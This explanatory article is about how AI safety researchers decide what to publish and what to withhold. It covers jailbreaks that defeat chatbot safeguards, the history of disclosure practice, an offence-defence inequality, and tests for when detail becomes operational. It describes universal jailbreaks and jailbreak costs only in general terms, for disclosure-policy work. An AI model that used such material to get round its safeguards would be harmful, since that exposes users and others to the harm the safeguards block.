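# Publishing AI safety research while withholding operational attack details

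## What does it mean to publish findings but withhold operational details?

AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail and how people could misuse them. Because some of their results would help an attacker, many researchers publish only part of what they find. They release the non-operational findings, which don't enable misuse. These include that a flaw exists, how common it is, why it arises and how to defend against it. They withhold the operational content, which someone could use to cause harm with little further work, such as a working software exploit, a complete attack prompt or a synthesis protocol.

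The practice is older than modern AI. Computer security specialists have argued for decades about when to publish software flaws, and biologists had a similar argument in 2011 and 2012 over two bird flu studies.

### An example: a jailbreak that works on several models

In a fictional example, a research team tests four chatbots from four different companies. As safeguards, the companies have trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter what users type and what the models answer. After some weeks the team finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. The jailbreak is universal because it works on all four chatbots and across a wide range of harmful requests.

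By then the team has measured how often the jailbreak succeeds on each model and worked out why the safeguards fail. It has also saved several hundred harmful answers on a server and built a filter that stops most of the attempts. Under a policy of withholding operational details, it might sort this material as follows.

| What the team holds | What the team does with it |
|---|---|
| Success rates | Publishes them |
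| The explanation of why the safeguards fail | Publishes it in general terms |
| The prompts | Keeps them from the public and sends them privately to the four companies |
| The harmful answers | Keeps them back, and reports only how many there were and how it graded them |
| The defence | Publishes it with test results, usually after the companies have had time to use it |

A prompt is dangerous because other people can reuse it until the company blocks it. An answer that contains correct instructions for a weapon stays dangerous even after that, because people can follow the instructions without the model.

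Findings and operational details are harder to separate than a table suggests. A skilled reader can rebuild a prompt from a precise enough explanation of the attack, and publishing a defence reveals something about the attack it blocks. The team has to judge how much work a reader would still need to do to carry out the attack, and how severe the harm would be if someone did that work.

Some groups publish a standing policy on what they withhold. Failure-First, a research project on weaknesses in language-model controllers, robot planners and systems of several AI agents, promises to describe "what fails and why, not how to make it fail". It publishes patterns and categories of flaws, but keeps working exploits, specific attack prompts and step-by-step instructions in a private repository. It also notifies the developer of an affected system before publishing. The policy also describes the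 project's methodology, datasets and tools as open source, so that other researchers can verify its findings. These commitments are hard to reconcile, because a reader who wants to check a success rate needs the prompts that produced it, which the project keeps private.

### Basic terms

The four companies in the example are vendors, the companies or projects that make or maintain the affected models or software and can fix them. The team would normally tell all four about the flaw privately before it publishes anything, then publish at an agreed or announced time. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the period between the notice and publication is called the embargo.

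Now suppose one of the chatbots runs on an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The maker can change the version on its own website, but it cannot patch the copies other people are running.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Publishing a jailbreak that does not work does not create this risk, because no one can use it in an attack.

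*Findings and Recommendations* (2012), from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), defines dual-use research as research with the "potential for both benevolent and malevolent applications". NSABB is an expert committee that advises the US government. Its members saw early on that much of the life sciences fits this definition, and they looked for narrower tests. One test, in NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), is whether misuse would take "little or no additional information" and only readily accessible expertise and materials. This is close to what "operational content" means.

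Uplift is how much more a person can do with a piece of information or a model than they could without it. A prompt that has circulated on public forums for a year gives almost no uplift when a researcher reprints it, and a model's answer that repeats a school textbook gives little. But the same answer could give a great deal of uplift to someone who was stuck because they lacked that information.

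### Software security: from secrecy to coordinated disclosure

In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, showed how open the internet was to attack. The US defence research agency DARPA then funded a group to coordinate responses, according to a February 2000 newsletter by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in a University of Fribourg chronology. That group, CERT (now the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws ever since.

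CERT at first worked as a clearing house. People sent it newly found flaws, and it verified them, alerted the vendors and published the details once there was a fix to publish with them. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Schneier (2001) wrote that because CERT would not publish before there was a fix, vendors had no reason to hurry, and many flaws stayed open for years. He added that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. Government Technology quoted one observer on the "constant belief" that CERT knew of flaws and told only the vendor.

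The full disclosure movement grew out of this frustration. Its supporters published flaws on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with code that demonstrated the attack. They argued that secrecy may protect attackers who already know about a flaw, since the researcher who reports it may not be the first to find it. They also argued that a vendor can deny a problem that is announced vaguely, or call it theoretical if the announcement gives a scientific description without code, and that outsiders can use demonstration code to test whether a patch works.

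Opponents of full disclosure pointed to the damage it caused. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and listed several worms whose makers had drawn on published demonstrations. ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* reported that Marcus Ranum, who founded a security software company, told a conference that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning people who run attack tools they could not have written.

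Schneier proposed comparing the positions by drawing the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. He called the area under the curve the window of exposure. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, and it jumps when someone writes a tool that automates the attack, because even unskilled people can then carry it out. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, though never to zero, since many people do not install patches. In these terms, both camps wanted to shrink the area, but they disagreed over whether limiting knowledge of the flaw or forcing a quick fix would shrink it more.

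Schneier supported full disclosure, with limits. He wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then publish on the date they had set. He thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use exploits, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when nobody could easily fix them and exploiting them would cause serious harm. By then CERT had also adopted a compromise, giving vendors 45 days' notice.

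In *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Microsoft renamed this middle position. It dropped its earlier phrase, "responsible disclosure", because the quarrel over it was getting in the way of cooperation. Under the policy, the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, or to CERT/CC or another coordinator who passes it on. The vendor can then offer a tested update or workaround before anyone shares details of the flaw or an exploit. If attacks are already under way, information can be published earlier, with a focus on how customers can protect themselves. Microsoft justified the delay by saying that, in its experience, exploitation becomes much more likely once details are public, but it gave no figures.

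Schneier argued in a separate essay that giving vendors a head start is a good idea only as long as full disclosure remains a threat. Coordinated disclosure, on this view, depends on the finder being free to publish anyway.

The definition of coordinated vulnerability disclosure in CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* includes disclosing "the existence of software vulnerabilities and their mitigations" to the public. Whether to release an exploit later is a separate decision. Software security researchers have often released one after the patch, so for them withholding mostly meant delaying publication. Policies such as Failure-First's set no date for publishing the prompts, and the closer precedent for that kind of withholding is in biology.

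### The H5N1 bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them. By 2011 it had killed roughly 60% of the people known to have caught it. That year, two research groups with US government funding reported that they had made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had submitted his to *Nature*.

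The US government asked NSABB to review both manuscripts before publication. In 2005, the board had reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus and concluded that they should be published openly. This time it advised against full publication, the first such recommendation in the life sciences. According to the press statement of December 2011, the papers should keep their general conclusions but omit "methodological and other details" that would let someone repeat the experiments. The World Health Organization described the cuts as the research methods and the specific mutations. The authors would add text on the purpose of the work and their laboratory safety measures. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) contains the official statements.

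The board members explained their reasoning in a joint article in January 2012. They judged the possible harm to be unusually large because a virus with these properties could cause a pandemic worse than that of 1918. They also saw a clear benefit in telling the world that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which had been uncertain until then. They thought publishing the result without the method would secure most of the benefit at the least risk. The board's advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back. The journals' editors would consider cuts only if health officials and flu researchers with a legitimate need could still see the full text.

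Nobody managed to set up such an arrangement. The 22 participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified for access, send the details securely to laboratories around the world and stop all the recipients from disclosing them. Some participants added that redaction would offer little protection, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

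The law was a further obstacle, because the United States and the Netherlands both control the export of technology, including information, that could serve as a weapon. In the US, basic research is normally exempt, but only while the researchers share it openly. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reported that the two groups lost this exemption when they agreed to limited distribution. At the board's March meeting, foreign experts could read the revised papers only under special export licences, on paper copies that they had to hand back. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said members had learned that sharing with "only some people and not others" would not be possible.

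An international agreement made restricting access even harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 briefing for US lawmakers, cites a WHO framework under which countries that supply flu virus samples are to share in the benefits of research on them. Some of those countries might have treated restricted access to the research as a breach and stopped sending samples.

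NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and changed its position. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. By 12 votes to 6 it recommended that Fouchier publish his data, methods and conclusions after further revision. The majority gave several reasons:

- The revised papers were not "immediately enabling". One of the authors had clarified that the altered virus, although it spread through the air, had not been lethal to ferrets that caught it that way.
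- New field data suggested that knowledge of the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains.
- Other countries might see the cuts as the United States keeping useful health information to itself, and cooperation on pandemics would suffer.

The six dissenters held that the Fouchier paper did enable near-term misuse, and they doubted that surveillance systems of the time could make quick use of the mutation data. Even the NSABB majority advised that the paper should not include any further information that would allow someone to build a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air between mammals.

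It is unclear how much the failure to arrange limited access influenced this decision. Imperiale described a choice between publishing fully and not publishing at all, and WRVO's report called this one big reason for the change. The board did not list it among the grounds for publication in its written findings, although it called for a secure way to share such information in future. The Congressional Research Service noted that the board never ranked its reasons. Both journals went on to publish. *Nature*'s editors decided that in future they would not consider cutting key details from a paper or limiting access to selected readers.

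The episode suggests that withholding part of a study is practical only if the missing part is hard to reconstruct from the rest and there is a lawful way to give it to those who need it. The decision is also easier early on, before the manuscript is finished. In this case, the US funding agency did not know that the results were dual use until the authors submitted them.

### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

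By 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, AI researchers faced the same question about what to withhold. Many have since borrowed procedures from software security, which assume that a vendor can fix the flaw and that users will install the fix. Those assumptions often don't hold for AI models.

Many AI flaws have no exact patch. A software bug usually sits in particular lines of code, which the vendor can replace. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, and there may be no single place to repair. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that a remedy may involve retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. A model also lacks distinct exploited and non-exploited states, since it may refuse a request nine times and give a harmful answer the tenth. A vendor can therefore often make a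 jailbreak rarer but cannot show that it is gone. The problem is greater for behavioural flaws, such as flattery or deception. Coordinated disclosure usually means staying silent until the fix is out, which sets no clear end date for flaws like these.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in *Securing AI* that fixes for machine learning systems often fix only part of a vulnerability and reduce performance. It recommended that researchers put more effort into mitigations, inform users as well as vendors, and release more demonstration exploits. It favoured releasing exploits because attacks on machine learning tended to be brittle, and defenders often could not tell whether their own system was affected without trying one. That advice suited an earlier generation of systems, where poor lighting or a noisy sensor could spoil an attack. It applies less to a jailbreak,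 which may be text that anyone can paste into a chat window. However, defenders still often need to try an attack to find out whether it affects their system, and keeping prompts private makes that harder.

Vendors train their AI models by similar methods, so models often share flaws, and an attack on one may work on others. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes an early case in which a weakness affected every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC asked whom it should notify. The inventors of the method could not repair products that others had built with it, and there was no list of the companies that used it.

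A more recent case, involving chatbots, is closer to the fictional team's. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) warned of flaws that affected a number of AI services. Cullen (2025), who wrote the notice, reports that several affected vendors issued statements and changed their services. The finders and CERT/CC at least had identifiable companies to contact. A finder who tells only one vendor leaves the others exposed, and if that vendor announces its fix early, attackers learn what to try elsewhere. If the finder tells every vendor, the embargo has to be long enough for the slowest one, and more people know about the flaw before it is public.

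**The maker of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.** When a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, one fix reaches every user. Fixes to ordinary software spread more slowly because each customer has to install the update, but most customers want it. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old files keep working, and a person who wants harmful answers has good reason to keep them. An embargo on a jailbreak prompt can give the maker time to improve the next release and warn businesses that have built on the current one, but the prompt will still work on existing copies after the embargo ends.

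## When does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

Before publishing a jailbreak prompt, a researcher has to estimate who would gain more from it, the people who want to misuse the model or the people trying to stop them. Security scholars call this the offence-defence balance, a term from international relations, where it compares how easy it is to attack with how easy it is to defend. A prompt can do much less damage once a vendor has blocked it on its own servers, but an embargo does little to make a prompt for an open-weight model safer to publish.

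### How true information can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), catalogued the ways in which true information can cause harm. He did not try to say how common these harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Four of his categories matter most for research on AI flaws:

- In a data hazard, specific data create the risk. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. A complete jailbreak prompt fits here too.
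- In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and a prominent warning about one of them shortens the search.
- A template hazard arises when people copy an example, such as a bad role model. Bostrom also mentions processes that a competitor might imitate. A paper that lays out an efficient routine for finding jailbreaks could create this hazard without printing a single prompt.

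Deleting the prompts from a paper addresses the data hazard but not the other hazards. In the fictional example of the four chatbots, attackers learn from the announcement alone that one prompt defeats all four and is worth looking for. Bostrom makes the same point about the nuclear bomb, arguing that demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed in copying it.

An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A researcher who withholds something may therefore do better to describe the whole result in general terms than to publish a detailed paper with conspicuous gaps.

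A hazard alone is not a reason to withhold information. Bostrom thought the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of the information are so much larger than the potential harm.

### What decides who gains

The legal scholar Peter Swire argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that whether to disclose depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He concluded that the computer security slogan "there is no security through obscurity" is right in some settings, and the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right in others.

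| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the information is already widely known | Open source: outsiders find and fix mistakes |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: secrecy is the better policy | Information sharing: the choice is hard, and it matters who receives the information |

Swire also explained why secrecy protects an army better than it protects software. A hidden defence works best against the first attack, but attackers can easily attack a firewall or a mass-market program again and again, learning from each attempt. The same is true of a chatbot, and even more of an open-weight model, which people can test unobserved on their own computers.

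Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, divided the two sides of Swire's table into smaller factors. They were responding to the debate over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from software security. OpenAI had called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", while two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile.

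Publishing helps attackers less if they would get the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from each other. Researchers often add that another team will soon publish the same thing, but if every team published for that reason, none would withhold anything. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision and suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

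Published research helps attackers only if they read it, understand it and have whatever else they need to apply it. A paper may contain everything required for an attack, or it may be one small part of a project that also takes money, equipment and skill. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since the design of a detection system shows them what to avoid.

People in the middle of the range of ability gain the most from a publication, because they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have found it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and its position depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight helps highly skilled people who nearly found it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one. A ready-made exploit extends the zone to people with almost no skill, as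 would a jailbreak prompt.

Publication helps defenders, like attackers, only if they did not already know of the problem and can act on the information. It helps more if it brings new people to work on a solution, but it is of little use to defenders unless a solution exists. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change could remove the weakness or whether it lies in the fundamentals of the system, and whether defenders could at least detect an attack.

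A fix also has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can change its code once for everybody. Other fixes require many people to act, and they may refuse if the fix is expensive or inconvenient.

These factors help explain why publishing habits differ so much between fields. In software, a vendor can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw without help. By contrast, when a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of many offices and hotels in 2003, he wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the whole system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where this kind of publishing was normal.

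Publishing favors attackers most strongly in nuclear engineering, where a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb but does not help anyone design a better bunker. Biology is close to this extreme. In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023), Jeff Kaufman points out that biology has no vendor to notify, that a specific fix can take years, and that protection could be enormously expensive. He regrets that people who work on biological risks cannot talk as freely as software researchers do, but thinks their level of caution is about right.

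### Why the software norm may not suit AI

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI research has the features that make openness work for software. Their main reason was that AI systems imitate people, so misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. If the public were told to trust voices less, people might also distrust genuine calls.

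Shevlane and Dafoe gave two reasons for caution about the common argument that research on AI misuse also helps to detect it. First, attackers can train or filter their output to get past a detector. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles left after a detector screened its output were harder to detect. Second, a detector that works in the laboratory may be impractical elsewhere. To catch fake voices, for example, somebody would have to monitor phone calls and put up with false alarms about real voices.

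Shevlane and Dafoe also noted that the defenders in these cases are often large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and might well reach the same insight without the paper, while smaller attackers might not. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not count the wider benefits of open science, such as outside scrutiny of AI laboratories, which they said could outweigh the harm.

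Their examples are mostly fake text and fake speech, and the argument fits some other AI flaws better than others. A jailbreak on a hosted chatbot is closer to a software flaw, because the vendor can at least make it rarer for every user at once. A jailbreak for an open-weight model is more like the master-key problem, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reports that Sam Marks has asked whether biosecurity might be a better comparison for AI than computer security, mainly because AI flaws, like biological ones, are hard to fix.

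### The choice as an inequality

The main factors fit into one line. Publish an item if:

**B > (1 − p) × A**

Here B is the expected harm that defenders avert because of the publication, A is the expected harm that attackers would add because of it if they did not already have the item, and p is the chance that they already have it. The term (1 − p) discounts the added harm because publication gives nothing new to attackers who already have the item.

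The benefit to defenders includes only what publishing adds. If a researcher has told the vendor privately and the vendor would fix the flaw anyway, the fix is not a benefit of publishing. Publishing can still help everyone else, such as users who learn that they need to update and developers who check their own products for the same mistake.

The table applies the inequality to two cases. **The numbers are invented**, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

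| | Software flaw, after the patch is out | Jailbreak prompt for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm defenders avert (B) | 40 | 10 |
| Harm attackers add if they lack the item (A) | 50 | 200 |
| Chance they already have it (p) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Discounted harm, (1 − p) × A | 20 | 80 |
| Result | Publish | Withhold |

Attackers are equally likely to have the item in both cases, so the answers differ because of what happens after publication. For the software flaw, the announcement leads many users to install the patch, leaving attackers fewer and fewer unpatched users to target. For the open-weight model, the prompt helps defenders protect only later releases and their own products, while copies already downloaded remain vulnerable.

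Under this inequality, publishing is the better choice when p, the researcher's estimate of the probability that attackers already know, is above 1 − B/A. With these numbers, p has to be above 0.2 for the software flaw and above 0.95 for the open-weight prompt.

For the software flaw, the answer depends on timing. Before the patch exists, publishing might let attackers cause 300 units of harm. The right-hand side is then 0.4 × 300 = 120, well above the 40 units that defenders avert, so the researcher should wait, which is the reasoning behind an embargo. The patch lowers A. Waiting won't lower A in the same way for the open-weight model, although p may rise over time as other people find the same prompt.

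Each item in a study needs its own test. Suppose that a general warning about the open-weight model averts 8 of the 10 units and would let attackers add only 15 of the 200. The right-hand side for the warning is 0.4 × 15 = 6, which is less than 8, so the researcher should publish it. Publishing the prompt as well would avert the remaining 2 units, but the right-hand side would be 0.4 × 185 = 74, so the prompt should stay private. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends a similar approach for biology, which is to estimate how much new information would help good and bad actors, then disclose it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

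A single value of p hides large differences between attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the same discount to the release of AI models rather than papers, and calculates it separately for each group. In its model, release adds to a group's capability only to the extent that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute. Under the baseline assumptions, sophisticated adversaries have about a 61% chance of having found a substitute after a year of restriction, compared with about 50% for ordinary defenders. Opportunistic attackers may have almost no chance, so release could give them nearly the full benefit.

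Commey's results also show how far the answer depends on the inputs. The model compares four policies:

- controlled access
- early access for chosen defenders, followed by public release
- open weights with safeguards
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

Over 2,048 combinations of assumed values, open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of cases and controlled access in 18.3%. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32.3% with a wider one. These shares reflect the assumptions and are not probabilities, so a researcher cannot use them to decide what to do with a particular result. The inequality has the same limitation because it does not supply the numbers, although it does require people who disagree to specify which number they disagree about.

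### The case for openness

Supporters of openness often begin with the full disclosure movement's point that attackers may already know about a flaw. In *Debating Full Disclosure*, Schneier rejected the assumption that hackers cannot find flaws on their own. Hall and colleagues add that the danger comes from the flaw itself, which exists whether or not anyone describes it.

This argument assumes that p in the inequality is close to 1. If so, the right-hand side is close to zero, and even a small benefit justifies publishing. The argument is most convincing for skilled attackers and for flaws that are easy to find, and weaker for amateurs, who may have heard of a jailbreak without being able to produce it.

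Restricting a model can be the better policy even when one powerful attacker is certain to have the same capability. Commey considers a state that already has an equivalent model. Restriction then does nothing to the state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, so it is the better policy only if the amateur misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh the lost defence.

Another argument is that secrecy protects vendors more than their customers. Vendors had little reason to fix flaws quickly while CERT kept them private, and Schneier added in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that customers bought the flawed products believing they were secure. He contrasted this with the telephone network, where public outage reports force companies to improve their service and let customers compare providers. Bostrom takes information hazards seriously, but he also observes that secrecy policies have often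 served special interests.

Pressure on vendors raises B, because a publication that forces a fix averts harm that a private report would not. This works only if the vendor can fix the flaw, which it cannot do in copies of an open-weight model already in circulation. The finding may exert most of the pressure even without the prompt. A published failure rate is embarrassing by itself, though a vendor can dispute a figure that outsiders cannot check.

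The last argument is that there are many defenders and no researcher knows them all, so private notice would miss many of them. Hall and colleagues trace the modern preference for openness to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the system. They argue that papers on attacks teach designers what to avoid, including designers of systems the researcher never looked at. Swire likewise found that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many outside users and no way to reach only the friendly ones.

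Having many potential defenders does not guarantee a large B. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's caution that open code improves security only if people actually study it and developers fix the flaws promptly. Defenders may also be slow. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) cites a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Because that figure covers only widely exploited flaws, it does not show that most disclosures lead to attacks. It does suggest that many users will not have time to patch a disclosed flaw if attackers want to exploit it.

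Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on it as the main protection. They do not argue for publishing everything at once, and they report that security researchers generally favour disclosure in stages.

### The case for restraint

The argument for restraint is strongest where the harm could be very large and permanent. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) applies this argument to AI systems that do research, which could produce new knowledge so quickly that the spread of dangerous information becomes irreversible. For biological risks, openness may not help defenders more than attackers.

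A small chance of a catastrophe can dominate A. Suppose the patched software flaw also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that causes 100,000 units of harm. This adds 100 to A, raising it from 50 to 150. The right-hand side of the inequality rises from 20 to 60, so the researcher should now withhold an item that looked safe to publish.

The weakness of this argument is that someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any result. If an unsupported guess were enough to block publication, nobody could publish anything about viruses or computer networks. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors help determine how much weight a catastrophic estimate deserves. It deserves more if the text would supply most of what an attacker needs and no defence is available, and less if the attacker would still need a laboratory and years of training. As Bostrom points out, ignorance also has dangers, and these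 are often greater than those of knowledge.

The other argument for restraint is that a researcher can publish a withheld item later but cannot take back a published one. This matters most when the estimates are uncertain and likely to improve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing averts 40 units of harm and that the discounted harm it causes is equally likely to be 10 or 60. The average harm is 35, so publishing now has an expected gain of 5. If the researcher instead waits until the true figure is clear and publishes only if it is 10, the gain is 30 half the time, or 15 on average. Waiting is better as long as the delay itself causes less than 10 units of harm.

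Delaying publication lets attackers who already know about the flaw keep using it, and leaves defenders outside the private circle unprepared. Private material can also leak. In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, Schneier argued after the H5N1 controversy that computers were not secure enough to protect existing research data, and that deleting technical details would not work. He made no claim about how harmful the flu papers were. A leak may give attackers the material while most defenders still lack it, which is worse than either publishing it or keeping it secret.

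Bostrom describes a further harm, norm hazard, that weighing the effects of any single paper would miss. Each convenient exception may weaken the general habit of truthful reporting, which is valuable and fragile. He thought this might be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness. The concern applies most to broad or unexplained withholding, and less when a researcher publishes the finding, says that a prompt is missing and explains why.

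## Which parts of a study count as operational?

A research team that applies the inequality to each item in its study will rarely have numbers to put into it. It can still compare the items by asking how close each one brings a reader to an attack:

- Are any steps missing, and how hard would they be to supply?
- Does the item name a target that people are using now?
- What skill would the reader still need?
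- Could the reader get the same thing elsewhere, and at what cost?
- Has a fix reached the people at risk?

An item is clearly operational if it is complete, works on something in use, takes little skill, is hard to get anywhere else and has no fix. Most items don't meet all five conditions. The questions cover only what attackers would gain, so the team still has to weigh the answers against what defenders would gain.

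### Applying the tests

Withholding a step protects people only if the step is hard to work out. In the H5N1 dispute, some flu experts thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out whatever the journals cut. A jailbreak prompt with one sentence blacked out may be just as easy to restore. The team can check by giving the redacted prompt to a colleague who has never seen the original and timing how long it takes them to make it work. That time estimates how long the redaction would delay a reader with similar skills.

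Naming a target matters a great deal for software. A reader who learns that one type of web server mishandles certain requests still has to find an affected server, unless the report names one, such as a hospital's. Naming the target matters less for chatbots, because a reader who has the prompt can try it on every leading chatbot within minutes, even if the team writes "Model A" instead of the product's name.

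The skill test has become harder to apply because attackers can ask an AI model for the expertise they lack. The AI company Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the least skilled users employed about 16 distinct attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic also found that AI could now carry out the later stages of a break-in for people without the technical knowledge those stages once required. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and the counts don't measure how well the techniques worked. Even so, a researcher who leaves out a step because only an expert could fill it in should check whether a model could too.

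To judge availability, the team has to search for the material and for close substitutes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared what it cost to break the safeguards of four models. Some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks that a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes. But somebody still had to choose the building blocks, combine them and test the result.

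The leaderboard's figures give a rough idea of what that work costs. Developing an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested cost $58. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. Publishing a finished prompt for Grok 4.5 would save a comparable attacker about $58, while publishing one for either of the strongest models could save thousands. A less skilled attacker would probably save more in both cases.

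Many different prompts can also have the same effect. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research that used combinations of simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. When a model is that vulnerable, withholding one prompt does little to stop an attacker who can find another.

The result of the availability test depends on the baseline, which is what the team assumes an attacker already has, such as a search engine, an older chatbot or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes the choice of baseline as an open question. A team should therefore state which baseline it used.

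The last test is whether a fix is in place. A vendor may have blocked the exact wording the team reported while a light paraphrase still gets through. The team should retest the prompt and some variants before treating the flaw as fixed. Any harmful answers the team has already saved remain harmful even after a complete fix.

### Why "operational" is a matter of degree

The team could describe the same jailbreak at several levels of detail. The hours in this table are invented.

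| What the team publishes | Work left for the reader |
|---|---|
| A sentence stating that the safeguards weaken in long conversations | 200 hours |
| A description of the stages of such a conversation | 40 hours |
| A prompt template with gaps | 5 hours |
| The full prompt | 10 minutes |
| A script that sends the prompt and collects the answers | Almost none |

The point in the table at which the finding becomes operational depends on who might misuse it and how severe the harm would be. If the team is mainly worried about bored teenagers, it can probably publish the description of the stages, because few of them would put in 40 hours. Withholding the template does little to stop a well-funded criminal group, which can easily put in that time. A team might print the full prompt if it produces only insults, but withhold even the description if the prompt produces instructions for a weapon.

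Vendors also treat harmful content as a matter of degree. Anthropic's bug bounty pays outsiders up to $35,000 for reporting a new universal jailbreak that gets answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, which Anthropic judges at its sole discretion.

Anthropic draws similar distinctions when it decides which cybersecurity requests its model Claude Fable 5 should answer. It treats high-level descriptions of attacks, questions about historical flaws and textbook security practices as benign, and it blocks requests to develop exploits. It aims to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, but is less concerned about flaws those models can find. Anthropic also blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", because the AI classifiers that screen requests cannot separate the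 categories perfectly. A research team may want a similar margin when it is unsure how much a passage gives away, but a wide margin keeps harmless findings from people who could use them.

Much of the work that Anthropic calls high-risk dual use is legitimate when the company being tested has authorised it, such as breaking into its systems to test its defences. A vendor can in principle verify that a user is a professional and treat them differently, but a researcher who publishes a paper openly can't screen its readers.

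### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, after an alleged jailbreak had led the US government to restrict access to Fable 5. It worked on the draft with its partners in Project Glasswing, which gives software developers access to a powerful model so they can fix flaws before attackers find them. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

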